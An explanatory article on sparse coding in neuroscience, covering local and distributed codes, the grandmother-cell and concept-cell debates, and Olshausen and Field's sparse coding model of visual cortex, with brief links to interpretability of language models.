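# Sparse coding in neuroscience and the idea of independent, single-meaning features in neural networks

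## What local, distributed and sparse codes are

Sparse coding represents each input by activating only a few elements of a large stock. Neuroscientists developed the idea to explain how the visual cortex represents images. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside artificial neural networks, later used it to break the internal activity of language models into parts that each have one meaning. Both uses relate to an older question about whether a brain or network represents something like a red triangle with a single element or only with a pattern across many elements. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) describes sparse coding as a compromise between these extremes, in which each item is represented by a relatively small subset of neurons that is still substantial in absolute number.

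### Neurons, receptive fields and units

Neurons communicate mainly by firing, which means producing brief electrical impulses. A neuron's firing rate is the number of impulses it produces in a given time, and much research on neural codes treats this number as the neuron's response. The receptive field of a visual neuron is the region of the visual field in which a stimulus changes its firing. Researchers also use the term more loosely for the pattern within that region that makes the neuron fire most.

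The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the area at the back of the brain where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Földiák notes that many neurons there respond strongly only to an elongated stimulus, such as a line or an edge, that lies in a small part of the visual field and has an orientation and width within a fairly narrow range. The best-known neurons of this kind are V1's simple cells. Their receptive fields consist of neighbouring strips, some where light increases the response and others where darkness does. Adding up the light on the first kind of strip and subtracting the light on the second roughly predicts the response.

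An artificial neural network consists of units, which many papers also call neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and outputs a single number, its activation, which is roughly analogous to a firing rate. The activations of *n* units, written as a list, form an activation vector, a point in *n*-dimensional space. Dehaene (2023) describes the activity of *n* biological neurons in the same way, and treats adding two vectors as superposing two groups of active neurons.

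### Thorpe's coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, many neurons represent each concept, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe showed that there is more than one way to get from a local code to a distributed one. He built four codes for sixteen objects, made by combining four colours with four shapes, using binary units that are each either on or off. Olah (2023) describes these codes in *Distributed Representations* and argues that they differ along two dimensions rather than one.

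| Code | Units needed | What a reader learns from one active unit | Two objects at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | The exact object, such as a red triangle | Both objects are clear |
| Semi-local | 8 | One property, such as red | The properties are clear, but not which colour goes with which shape |
| Semi-distributed | 6, in the version worked out below | A shortlist of colours or of shapes | Even the colours and shapes are uncertain |
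| Highly distributed | 4 | Half of the sixteen objects drop out | The two patterns merge, often into the pattern of another object |

The local code has a unit for the red triangle, another for the red square, and so on. It can represent any set of objects by switching on their units, although having a unit for every object looks wasteful. Olah points out that a later unit that takes a weighted sum of these sixteen can also respond to any chosen group, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. However, adding a fifth colour requires four new units, and whatever the system has learned about red triangles does not carry over to red squares, because the two have no unit in common.

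The semi-local code assigns four units to colour and four to shape. A fifth colour requires only one more unit, and the codes for red objects resemble one another, as the objects themselves do. But the code is ambiguous when a red triangle and a blue square appear together. The units for red, blue, triangle and square all switch on, just as they would for a red square and a blue triangle. This is a form of what neuroscientists call the binding problem. One remedy for vision, suggested in the Toronto slides, is to keep a separate map of the visual field for each property, so that properties at the same location are assigned to the same object.

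In the semi-distributed code, colour and shape still have separate groups of units, but the colours share units with one another, and so do the shapes. Units A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square. Six units are enough for such a code. Suppose that A and B mean green, A and C mean red, B and C mean blue, and C alone means yellow, with a similar scheme for shape on D, E and F. An active A then narrows the colour to green or red. With two objects of different colours, four of the six possible pairs of colours switch on all three colour units, and the remaining two pairs look like a single colour. (If activity could add up, so that a unit shared by two colours fired twice as strongly, all six pairs would give different totals. Binary units rule this out.)

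The highly distributed code gives each of the 16 objects its own pattern over four binary units, which uses all 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. Each unit is on for eight of the objects, which need not share a colour or shape. If one object has the pattern 0011 and another has 0101, the two together produce 0111, which is the pattern of a third object. Földiák calls objects that appear by accident in this way "ghost" items.

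The semi-local and highly distributed codes save units in different ways, so placing them on a single scale from local to distributed can be misleading. The semi-local code describes objects through their properties, whereas the highly distributed code packs more items into the population than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small artificial networks, observes that neuroscience and deep learning each use "distributed" in both senses. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a commentary on a debate among psychologists, had already judged the two terms a poor description of neural coding strategies and called for a better taxonomy.

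### How many messages a code can carry

Sparseness depends on the activity ratio, the fraction of units active at any one time. *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) places local codes near the lowest ratio and dense codes at about one half. Ratios above one half need no separate treatment, because swapping "on" and "off" brings them back down without losing information. Sparse codes have low ratios but enough active units to form combinations. No sharp boundary separates them from local or dense codes.

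A population of 100 binary units shows what the combinations are worth:

- If exactly one unit is active, there are 100 possible messages.
- If exactly ten are active, there are 100!/(10! × 90!) = 17,310,309,456,440 messages, or about 17 trillion.
- If any pattern is allowed, there are 2¹⁰⁰ messages, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

In bits (the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify a message), these come to about 6.6, 44 and 100. The ranking reverses if one counts information per active unit. The local code carries 6.6 bits for its one active unit, the ten-unit code 4.4 bits for each of its ten, and the unrestricted code 2 bits for each of the fifty or so active in a typical pattern. Neural activity consumes energy, so Földiák and Endres count economy among the advantages of sparse codes.

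They also doubt that a brain has much use for the largest of these numbers. Adding forty binary neurons to a dense code multiplies its capacity by about a trillion, which they estimate is enough to cover every moment of a lifetime. With billions of neurons, nearly all of the capacity would go unused.

A dense code's large capacity comes with more interference between patterns. Two random patterns with ten active units out of 100 share one active unit on average, while two random half-active patterns share about 25. Suppose a system stores a million random patterns and two objects appear at once, turning on every unit that belongs to either. In the dense code, an average of between one and two other stored patterns will also have all their units on, so they will seem to be present. In the ten-unit code, the average is about 0.006. This agrees with Földiák's summary that a local code can hold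 an unlimited number of items at the same time, a sparse code several, and a dense code one.

Similar trade-offs affect learning. A system with a local code can learn a response to an item in a single trial without changing its responses to other items, but the new response will not extend to similar items. A dense code generalizes automatically, often where it should not, and learning something new may require retraining on everything learned before. A sparse code generalizes only between items whose patterns overlap. Whether that is useful depends on which items overlap, and the activity ratio does not measure this.

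### Population sparseness and lifetime sparseness

Population sparseness means that few units are active for a given input, while lifetime sparseness means that a given unit is active for few inputs. Some researchers prefer to call lifetime sparseness "selectivity", since it describes how selective a single unit is.

For binary units the two averages are equal, because both are the number of marks divided by the size of the grid. But codes with the same average can be very different. With 100 units and 100 inputs, the same ten units might respond to every input while the other ninety never respond. Each input then activates only 10% of the population, but none of the ten working units distinguishes one input from another. Alternatively, all 100 units might respond to the same ten inputs and stay silent for the rest. Each unit is then selective, because it is active for only 10% of inputs,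 but the population is always either silent or fully active. Földiák and Endres use perfectly correlated units, as in this second example, to show that selective units do not guarantee a sparse code.

The difference matters in experiments because recording one neuron's responses to many stimuli samples a column, whereas the claim that few neurons are active at once is about rows. For graded responses, the average sparseness of the columns can also differ from that of the rows, depending on the measure.

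### Few active, independently active, one meaning each

Discussions of sparse coding often run together three claims about the elements of a code:

- **Few active:** only a small share of the elements is active for any one input.
- **Independently active:** knowing the state of one element leaves the probabilities for the others unchanged. This is a stronger condition than an absence of correlation.
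- **One meaning each:** each element stands for a single thing, so that a reader can interpret it without consulting the others. In interpretability the word for such an element is monosemantic, and an element with several unrelated meanings is polysemantic.

A code can be sparse even if its units don't each have a single meaning. Földiák imagines assigning each item a random subset of units. With ten of 100 units active, this code is as sparse as one built from meaningful properties, but each unit is active for a random tenth of all items. An observer could recognize a stored item from its full pattern but would learn nothing about what it resembles. Földiák considers what the units stand for much more significant than sparseness.

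Even extreme selectivity leaves the number of meanings open. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), an analysis of cells in the human medial temporal lobe (a region important for memory), relates the fraction of stimuli that activate a cell to three other numbers:

sparsity = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total number of concepts

The analysis puts this fraction at about 6 in 10,000 for most cells. If only one concept is active at a time, that figure fits equally well with about 1,700 concepts, where each cell responds to one, or 10,000 concepts, where each cell responds to six. We therefore can't tell from the fraction alone whether a cell has a single meaning.

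Independent cells do not necessarily have single meanings either. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) gives an example with two cells. The objects vary in colour, *x*₁ (1 for red, 0 for blue), and shape, *x*₂ (1 for square, 0 for triangle). One cell carries *x*₂. The other carries *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which is 1 when the two values differ, as they do for red triangles and blue squares. If all four objects are equally common, the cells are independent, and together they identify the object without error, but neither cell alone carries colour. The code is also not sparse, because each cell is active half the time.

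Units can have clear meanings and still depend on one another. In Thorpe's local code, one active unit guarantees that the other fifteen are off. In his semi-local code, an active red unit rules out green for a single object. Földiák and Endres call independence or near-independence necessary but not sufficient for an "explicit" code, in which a reader can decode each aspect of an item from part of the pattern. The semi-local code's components are independent only if we treat colour as a whole and shape as a whole as the components, and only if every colour is equally likely to occur with every shape. If most triangles were red, the units for red and triangle would often be active together, but their meanings would not change.

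The claims may still support one another under further assumptions. According to *Complete or Sparse* (2026), recent theory on independent components in nonlinear systems suggests that neural populations recover latent variables (the hidden quantities that generated their data) only up to an arbitrary linear transformation. A population could therefore contain all the right variables while every neuron carried a mixture of them. The paper offers a proof that the statistically optimal code matches individual neurons to individual variables when the latent variables are sparse and neural activity cannot fall below zero. This is a reason to expect sparseness and single meanings to occur together under those conditions, but evidence is needed to show that a brain or a language model meets them.

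## The view that single neurons carry single meanings

The idea that one neuron can have one meaning came from recordings of animals' visual systems. In 1953 Horace Barlow, a British neuroscientist, described cells in the frog's retina as "bug detectors". Six years later Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues at MIT reported that the cells carrying signals out of the frog's eye fell into five classes, each responding to a different pattern of light in space and time. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, admitted that he had not believed much of this at first, but he described the cells as performing "feature extraction", an early step in recognizing more complex patterns.

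### From feature detectors to gnostic neurons

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found similarly selective cells in the visual cortex. In his Nobel lecture, Hubel recalled that diffuse light had no effect on the cells he recorded in cat V1, but some cells responded when a spot moved across a screen in one direction and not in the other. He and Wiesel later distinguished V1's simple cells from its complex cells. *Selectivity and invariance for visual object perception* explains that the exact position of the stimulus matters less for complex cells.

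From one stage to the next, cells became more selective about the pattern and more tolerant of where it appeared. If this continued far enough, a cell might respond only to one person's face, wherever and however it appeared. In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel wrote that how far such analysis could go was "anyone's guess", according to *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002), a history by one of the neuroscientists involved. Hubel later doubted that a cell for one's grandmother exists, but conceded that there was "no good alternative to offer", as quoted by the philosopher of science Ann-Sophie Barwich in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019).

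In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski went further and predicted that single neurons would represent complex stimuli such as faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. He called them gnostic neurons and expected them to be grouped in "gnostic fields", each devoted to one kind of thing. Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy suggested how such cells could arise, and the effects of brain damage suggested that they were grouped. Removing a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area low on the side of the brain, impaired its ability to tell objects apart by sight, and some people with brain damage lost the ability to recognize one kind of thing, such as faces.

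Gross's laboratory soon found neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and faces. Konorski took them as confirmation, but Gross thinks most face cells fail a strict test. Even the most selective ones usually fire, if more weakly, to a variety of faces, and many respond to particular aspects of a face. This suggests to him that a specialized group of cells represents a specific grandmother. There was also little good evidence of cells for fruit or tree branches, which matter to monkeys too. Training could, however, make some cells highly specific to arbitrary objects.

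### Barlow's neuron doctrine

Barlow gave the view its most general form in *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* (1972). The paper proposes five speculative "dogmas", which The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. In paraphrase:

1. To understand how the nervous system works, we should look at interactions between cells, not at anything larger or smaller.
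2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to redundant patterns in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those symbolized by a word.
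5. A high firing rate corresponds to high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

Barlow thought that representing a scene takes several active neurons, just as describing it usually takes several words. In 1890, William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached. Barlow thought one cell could not capture the many dimensions of a visual percept, so he proposed "cardinal" cells instead. As Gross explains, cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous.

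Barlow's doctrine therefore claims that few neurons are active and that each has one meaning, but none of the five dogmas requires neurons to fire independently of one another. His interest in redundancy led to the theory of efficient coding, which underlies the sparse coding models of the 1990s. Treating firing rate as certainty also gives him an answer to Gross's observation about face cells. A grandmother cell's weak firing at the sight of a great-aunt could indicate low certainty that the grandmother is present, rather than a second meaning.

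The vision scientist David Marr agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells are doing. But he objected that describing the cells, including what makes them fire, leaves out the computational theory, an account of what problem the system is solving and why.

Later experiments gave some support to the focus on single cells. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, report that significant numbers of neurons perform at levels that compare favourably with the behaviour of the whole animal. A neuron that distinguishes two stimuli this well is clearly informative, but it could still respond to many unrelated things outside the experiment.

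### How the grandmother cell became a foil

Lettvin introduced the grandmother cell around 1969, in a tall tale for his students at MIT. In the story, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch works on mother cells before moving on to grandmother cells. He finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she is alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is, but he can't say who cooked the blintzes he remembers eating every Thursday.

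The name spread so fast that Barlow criticized the idea in 1972 without defining it. Gross observes that textbooks often use the idea as a straw man or foil for theories in which a pattern of activity across many neurons represents an object. Barlow later adopted the term. Barwich quotes him calling it "flippant, incomplete, and not quite accurate", but widely understood.

Even in the joke, thousands of cells share one meaning. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) objects that it found no reported case of a person losing the ability to recognize a single, highly familiar object. If grandmother cells caused recognition, one might expect brain damage to produce such a loss occasionally. But if each cell has many copies, losing one or two would change little, and a stroke or injury is unlikely to destroy every copy while sparing the neurons around them. The missing cases are therefore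 weak evidence against grandmother cells, but the view still lacks the causal evidence that Akakhievitch's operation would have supplied.

### Recordings from human patients

The best-known evidence for highly specific neurons comes from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to find where a patient's seizures begin, and researchers can use the electrodes to record nearby neurons. Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons this way in the hippocampus and other parts of the medial temporal lobe of eight patients.

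Each patient first saw about 90 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. In a later session, the researchers showed several different views of the people and things whose pictures had produced responses. Across these later sessions, they recorded 343 single neurons and 650 small clusters of neurons whose impulses they could not separate. Of these 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture.

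To test for invariance, the researchers measured how well a unit's firing separated all the pictures of one person or thing from the other pictures, and compared the result with those for random groupings of pictures. Fifty-one units passed, 39% of those that responded and 5% of all those recorded. One fired to several photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, pictures of her in costume and her written name. Researchers later called such neurons concept cells.

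These results are hard to explain as responses to simple visual features, since a photograph and a written name look almost nothing alike. They also show the combination of selectivity and tolerance that Konorski had expected. However, each test covered only a few of the people and things the patient knew.

### How many things one cell responds to

Waydo and colleagues (2006) used the number of responses in such recordings to estimate how selective the cells are, measured as *a*, the proportion of distinct stimuli to which a given neuron responds. Suppose, for example, that researchers record from 50 neurons while showing a patient pictures of 90 different things, and that the patient can recognize 10,000 things.

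- If each neuron responds to exactly one of the 10,000, the chance that its one thing is among the pictures is 90/10,000, or 0.9%. Researchers would expect 0.45 responsive neurons per session, or about one in every two sessions.
- If each neuron responds to 0.2% of things, the chance that at least one picture works is 1 − 0.998⁹⁰, or about 16%. Researchers would expect about eight responsive neurons.
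- If each neuron responds to 1% of things, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, which gives about thirty.

Finding responsive neurons regularly with so few pictures therefore suggests that a typical one also responds to things outside the set. Otherwise the researchers would have needed extraordinary luck in choosing the pictures. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010), a reply to a defence of grandmother cells, gives Waydo and colleagues' estimate that between 0.2% and 1% of neurons respond to a familiar item. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so the lower figure amounts to two million for each item.

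The same analysis suggests that each neuron may respond to 50–150 objects, if a person can recognize 10,000–30,000 things and a neuron responds to 0.5% of them. The 0.5% figure may be too high, because the researchers chose pictures that their patients were likely to know well, and because electrodes easily miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session. The two-population analysis of 2014 put the figure for most cells well below 0.2%.

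Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who defends grandmother cells, suggested that the 50–150 stimuli might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that *a* is a proportion of distinct stimuli. If a neuron responded to one person only, *a* would be one divided by the number of things the patient could recognize. A value of at least 0.002 would then mean that the patient could recognize at most 1/0.002 = 500 things, which they considered far too few.

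### The dispute over what counts as a grandmother cell

Bowers had reopened the question in 2009 by arguing that findings from neuroscience are compatible with localist models, which is what psychologists call models that use a local code. In his version of the hypothesis, a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category, such as a well-known person or a word, and less strongly to similar ones, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. Bowers argued that the hypothesis depends on whether a neuron *codes for* more than one thing, since a neuron that codes for only one can still *respond to* several.

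Plaut and McClelland, who build models with distributed codes, object that Bowers never defines "codes for". They also doubt that recordings could show that a neuron codes for one thing. They discuss a study that used 27 faces, in which only one of 850 neurons stood out, firing strongly to one face and weakly to another. That neuron might have been responding to some aspect of the face that was distinctive in that set. A localist could say that the other neurons were silent because they code for faces not shown, but the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too. To prove that it coded for only one thing, researchers would have to test it on all possible things.

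Their more fundamental objection concerns what counts as one thing. Bowers presumably recognized the piece of toast he ate on the morning of 28 February 2009, but he had never seen it before, so he could not have had a neuron for it. If he used a neuron for toast in general, it would respond the same way to different breads and degrees of toasting, though these differences sometimes matter. Adding neurons for subtypes doesn't solve the problem, because there will always be finer distinctions. If instead each remembered piece of toast has its own neuron and all of these neurons contribute to recognizing the next piece, the code is no longer local.

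Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), who both worked on the human recordings, argued instead that local, sparse and distributed codes lie on a continuum. They said that real data make it hard to draw boundaries between these codes, and that measuring sparseness would be more useful than sorting neurons into kinds. But we can't determine how many meanings a neuron has from its degree of sparseness, so this proposal does not answer Bowers's question.

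Bowers replied that his critics keep rejecting a view "that no one ever held". In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he repeats his answer to the argument about particular objects. McClelland needs a neuron for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip neuron is enough, and the vividness of each flower may come from the other neurons active at every level of his visual system. Bowers defends single neurons as the basis for identifying familiar categories, but he concedes that a pattern across many neurons may represent everything else about the tulip, which is much of what Plaut and McClelland wanted.

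The emphasis on familiarity affects which experiments count as evidence against grandmother cells. In 2017 Chang and Tsao found that neurons in monkeys responded to dimensions along which faces vary, and concluded that single face cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers points out that the monkeys were looking at unfamiliar human faces, for which no one predicts dedicated cells. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019), in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, extend this complaint to the main evidence against the hypothesis. The complaint is fair, but discounting that evidence does not provide any evidence that grandmother cells exist.

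Defenders also disagree about the definition of a grandmother cell. Max Coltheart commented under Bowers's post that a grandmother is a single person, not a category, so a cell for any category, however narrow, is not a grandmother cell.

Graded responses also don't settle whether single neurons carry single meanings. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996) recorded from 14 face-selective neurons in monkeys and estimated that *N* neurons could distinguish about 3 × 2^(0.4*N*) faces with 50% accuracy, or 48 faces for ten neurons and 192 for fifteen. They took this exponential growth as proof of a distributed code. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, reproduced the pattern in a simulated network that had one unit for each known face. A unit for his great-aunt would respond more to his grandmother, who looked like her, than to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. Its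 response therefore helps distinguish those two faces even though the unit codes for neither, and recording more such units adds information.

Page's result makes the localist view harder both to refute and to confirm. Almost any neuron with graded responses responds most to some stimulus. His definition also requires that every familiar item have at least one unit that responds more to it than to any other item, and that this peak response signal that the item is present. Recordings of a few neurons can't establish either condition, and the second depends on how the rest of the brain uses the neuron's output.

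### Whether a cell with a meaning can belong to a population code

Barwich treats the grandmother cell as an instructive failure. In her account, researchers largely abandoned the idea without disproving it, partly because they never settled what a grandmother cell was. It was unclear whether such a cell would respond only to sight or also to a voice or a smell, and whether it stood for one particular grandmother or for grandmothers in general.

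She argues that sparse coding explains the human recordings better. Cells that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*, which suggests a network of learned associations. When patients saw a picture that blended Bill Clinton with George Bush, the cells' activity followed which man the patient reported seeing. Things shown close together in time could become linked in a cell's responses. In the grandmother cell theory, by contrast, specificity comes from a hierarchy that combines simple visual features into more complex ones.

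This evidence bears more on how cells acquire their responses than on how many meanings they have. A grandmother cell could also learn by association and respond according to what a person believes they are seeing. The response to Kudrow is harder to reconcile with the single-meaning view, although a defender could say that the cell's one meaning is *Friends*. The disagreement then depends on what counts as one thing, the question Plaut and McClelland raised.

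Asim Roy, an information systems researcher, thinks Barwich's distinction fails altogether. In a 2020 commentary on her article, he notes that grandmother cells, as originally conceived, responded across several senses, which already requires associative learning. He also argues that, by definition, one can't assign a meaning to the activity of a single neuron in a population code. Concept cells do have such meanings, so he concludes that they can't belong to a population code, even a sparse one. Roy adds an estimate that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe are abstract. That is close to the share of *responsive* units that passed the invariance test in 2005, but only about 5% of all recorded units passed.

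The argument holds if one accepts its first premise. Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, takes that premise from researchers who say the units of a distributed code make sense only in combination. But the definition of a distributed code by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart does not require this. Thorpe's semi-local code for coloured shapes meets their definition because it takes a second unit to represent a red triangle, even though the unit for red has a clear meaning.

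Roy (2017) gives a similar biological example, quoting Keiji Tanaka, who found cells in the inferior temporal cortex that respond to shapes such as stars. Tanaka concluded that most cells there represent features of an object's image rather than the whole image. A combination of cells therefore represents the object, and each cell may have its own meaning.

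## Olshausen and Field's sparse coding model and what it assumes

The best-known sparse coding model also represents an image as a combination of elements, but its elements come from photographs rather than recordings of neurons. Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, published it in 1996 to explain why V1's simple cells respond to small, oriented patterns. They drew on the older theory of efficient coding, which holds that sensory systems waste as little as possible when representing the inputs an animal normally encounters.

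### Redundancy, entropy and sparseness

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays along a sensory pathway recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing comparatively little information. Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. Barlow assumed that each nerve fibre either carries an impulse or does not in a short interval. If the number of fibres is fixed, a relay can reduce redundancy only by using fewer impulses on average, so it should encode common inputs with few impulses and rare inputs with many.

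Barlow's smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. There are 4! = 24 ways to pair the four input patterns with the four output patterns without losing information. Barlow supposed that A and B both fire rarely and that B hardly ever fires without A. The numbers below are invented to fit that description, and the outputs follow his rule.

| Input | Intervals per 1,000 | Output |
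|---|---|---|
| Neither | 855 | Neither |
| A alone | 95 | X alone |
| A and B | 45 | Y alone |
| B alone | 5 | X and Y |

Output fibre Y copies input B, and output fibre X fires whenever inputs A and B differ. The inputs use 190 impulses per 1,000 intervals and the outputs use 150. With these numbers, the outputs are also independent. X fires in 100 intervals and Y in 50, so independent fibres would coincide in five, and X and Y do. A and B coincide in 45 intervals, but would coincide in only seven if they were independent. Barlow pointed out that one could not understand a fibre like X from the responses to either input alone, and he predicted that the outputs of sensory relays may correspond to rather complex features of their inputs.

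He also speculated that very few neurons, perhaps only one at a time, represent everything we experience at a given moment. A skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with about four words a second from a 10,000-word vocabulary, which is at most 53 bits a second. Ten impulses a second, each from any one of a million cells, could carry up to 199 bits a second.

By 1989 Barlow had made independence an explicit aim. In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) reasoned that an animal can't judge whether an event predicts a reward unless it knows how often the event happens anyway. If the elements of a code are independent, the animal can work out how often any combination of them occurs from their individual frequencies. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* calls such a code factorial, because the probability of an input is the product of the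 probabilities of its code symbols.

One can look for such a code using entropy, the average information in bits. The joint entropy of all the elements never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies, and the two are equal only when the elements are independent. A code that preserves all the information while lowering the sum therefore removes dependence. In the two-fibre example, the joint entropy stays at about 0.76 bits, while the sum falls from 0.87 to 0.76.

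Other researchers looked for learning rules that could find codes like this. In *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, Olshausen (1996) counts Földiák's 1990 algorithm among the methods for sparse or minimum-entropy coding. The algorithm used anti-Hebbian learning, which strengthens the inhibition between units that are often active together and so makes them less likely to duplicate one another.

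Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, applied Barlow's theory to six photographs of natural scenes from England and Greece, though he did not claim that six images could prove it. He compared codes built from Gabor functions, which are waves that fade with distance from a central point and closely resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. Each code had about as many elements as the image had pixels, but when the functions were tuned like simple cells, a subset of the elements could transmit the information. Field described this as turning higher-order redundancy, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, into first-order redundancy, which lies in how each element's responses are distributed.

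Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, distinguished sparse distributed coding from compact coding, which describes the input with fewer elements. A sparse distributed code keeps the same number of elements. All are equally likely to respond across a class of images, but each is unlikely to respond to any one image. Field proposed high kurtosis, meaning a distribution with a sharp peak and heavy tails, as a sign of such a code. In 55 natural scenes, kurtosis was highest when the code's bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

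Barlow later conceded that "reduction" had been the wrong emphasis. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he noted that the two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, whereas V1 alone probably has about a billion neurons. Capacity therefore seems to increase, and since the cortex cannot create information about the image, redundancy seems to increase too. He also argued that compressed codes, which keep many neurons active at once, make it hard to count how often any one thing occurs. He proposed instead that coding should make hidden redundancy explicit, which is close to what Field had described.

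### An image as a weighted sum

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked what dictionary an algorithm would learn from natural images if its only aims were to preserve information and keep the code sparse. They described a patch of an image as a weighted sum of basis functions:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness of the pixel at position (*x*, *y*). Each basis function φᵢ is a picture the size of the patch, and the coefficient *a*ᵢ sets how much of it to add. A negative coefficient adds the picture with light and dark reversed. The coefficients change from image to image, but the dictionary changes only through learning.

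The algorithm chooses both by minimizing a cost:

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. The second is the sparseness penalty, where λ sets its importance relative to the error and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of the function *S*, namely |*x*|, log(1 + *x*²) and −e^(−*x*²), and all gave similar results.

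These functions penalize activity spread over many coefficients more than the same activity concentrated in a few. For example, the coefficients 1 and 1 have the same sum of squares, 2, as the coefficients √2 and 0. With |*x*|, the penalty is 2 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second, and with log(1 + *x*²) it is 1.39 and 1.10. A penalty on the squares would be 2 for both pairs, so it would not favour the sparser one.

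To infer the coefficients for one image, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and adjusts each coefficient until the cost stops falling. Apart from constant factors, the rate of change is:

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

The first term, the filter response *b*ᵢ = Σₓ,ᵧ φᵢ(*x*, *y*) *I*(*x*, *y*), measures how well the image matches the basis function. *C*ᵢⱼ, the same kind of sum for two basis functions, measures their overlap. If two functions overlap positively, a positive coefficient for one pushes the other's coefficient down. The last term, which depends on the slope *S*′ of the penalty, pushes each coefficient towards zero. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) interpret the three terms as a network in which each unit receives input from the image, signals from other units and inhibition from itself.

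After inferring coefficients for a batch of images, the algorithm updates the dictionary:

Δφᵢ(x, y) = η ⟨[I(x, y) − Î(x, y)] aᵢ⟩

*Î* is the reconstructed image, η is the learning rate, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. If the reconstruction is usually too dark at some pixel when *a*ᵢ is positive, φᵢ becomes brighter there. An image does not change a basis function whose coefficient for that image is zero.

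Doubling a basis function and halving its coefficient leaves the image unchanged but lowers the sparseness penalty. Olshausen explains that without a constraint, the basis functions would grow without bound. He and Field therefore adjusted the length of each function so that every coefficient had the same variance. This also discourages a code in which only a few units ever respond.

### Why principal components fail

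Principal components analysis, a standard method for compact coding, also represents an image as a weighted sum. It finds orthogonal basis functions that capture as much of the variance as possible, and makes their coefficients uncorrelated. When Olshausen and Field applied it to 8 × 8-pixel patches of natural scenes, most of the 64 components looked nothing like known receptive fields. They spread across the whole patch. The first few looked oriented, but only because they combined a small number of broad, low-frequency waves, which account for most of the variance in natural scenes.

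The method is limited because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. An edge appears where waves of many frequencies line up at the same place. Pairwise correlations determine how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. Olshausen and Field reported that the method produced identical-looking components from images with the same wave strengths but randomly shifted waves. Shifting the waves destroys the edges, so the original components could not have depended on the edges.

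A second demonstration in their workshop paper used an image of squiggly lines. They measured the joint probabilities for every pair of pixels within an eight-pixel radius and synthesized a new image to match them, but it lacked the oriented structure of the original. When they instead matched the joint probabilities of all nine pixels in 3 × 3 blocks, the lines reappeared. Pairwise statistics don't capture lines because a line involves at least three points.

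### Training on natural images

Before using photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on images they had built. Each image was a sum of a few active pixels, a few gratings or a few overlapping Gabor functions. The algorithm started from random basis functions and recovered the right components each time. It can therefore find sparse components when they exist, even if they overlap, but these tests do not show whether natural images have them.

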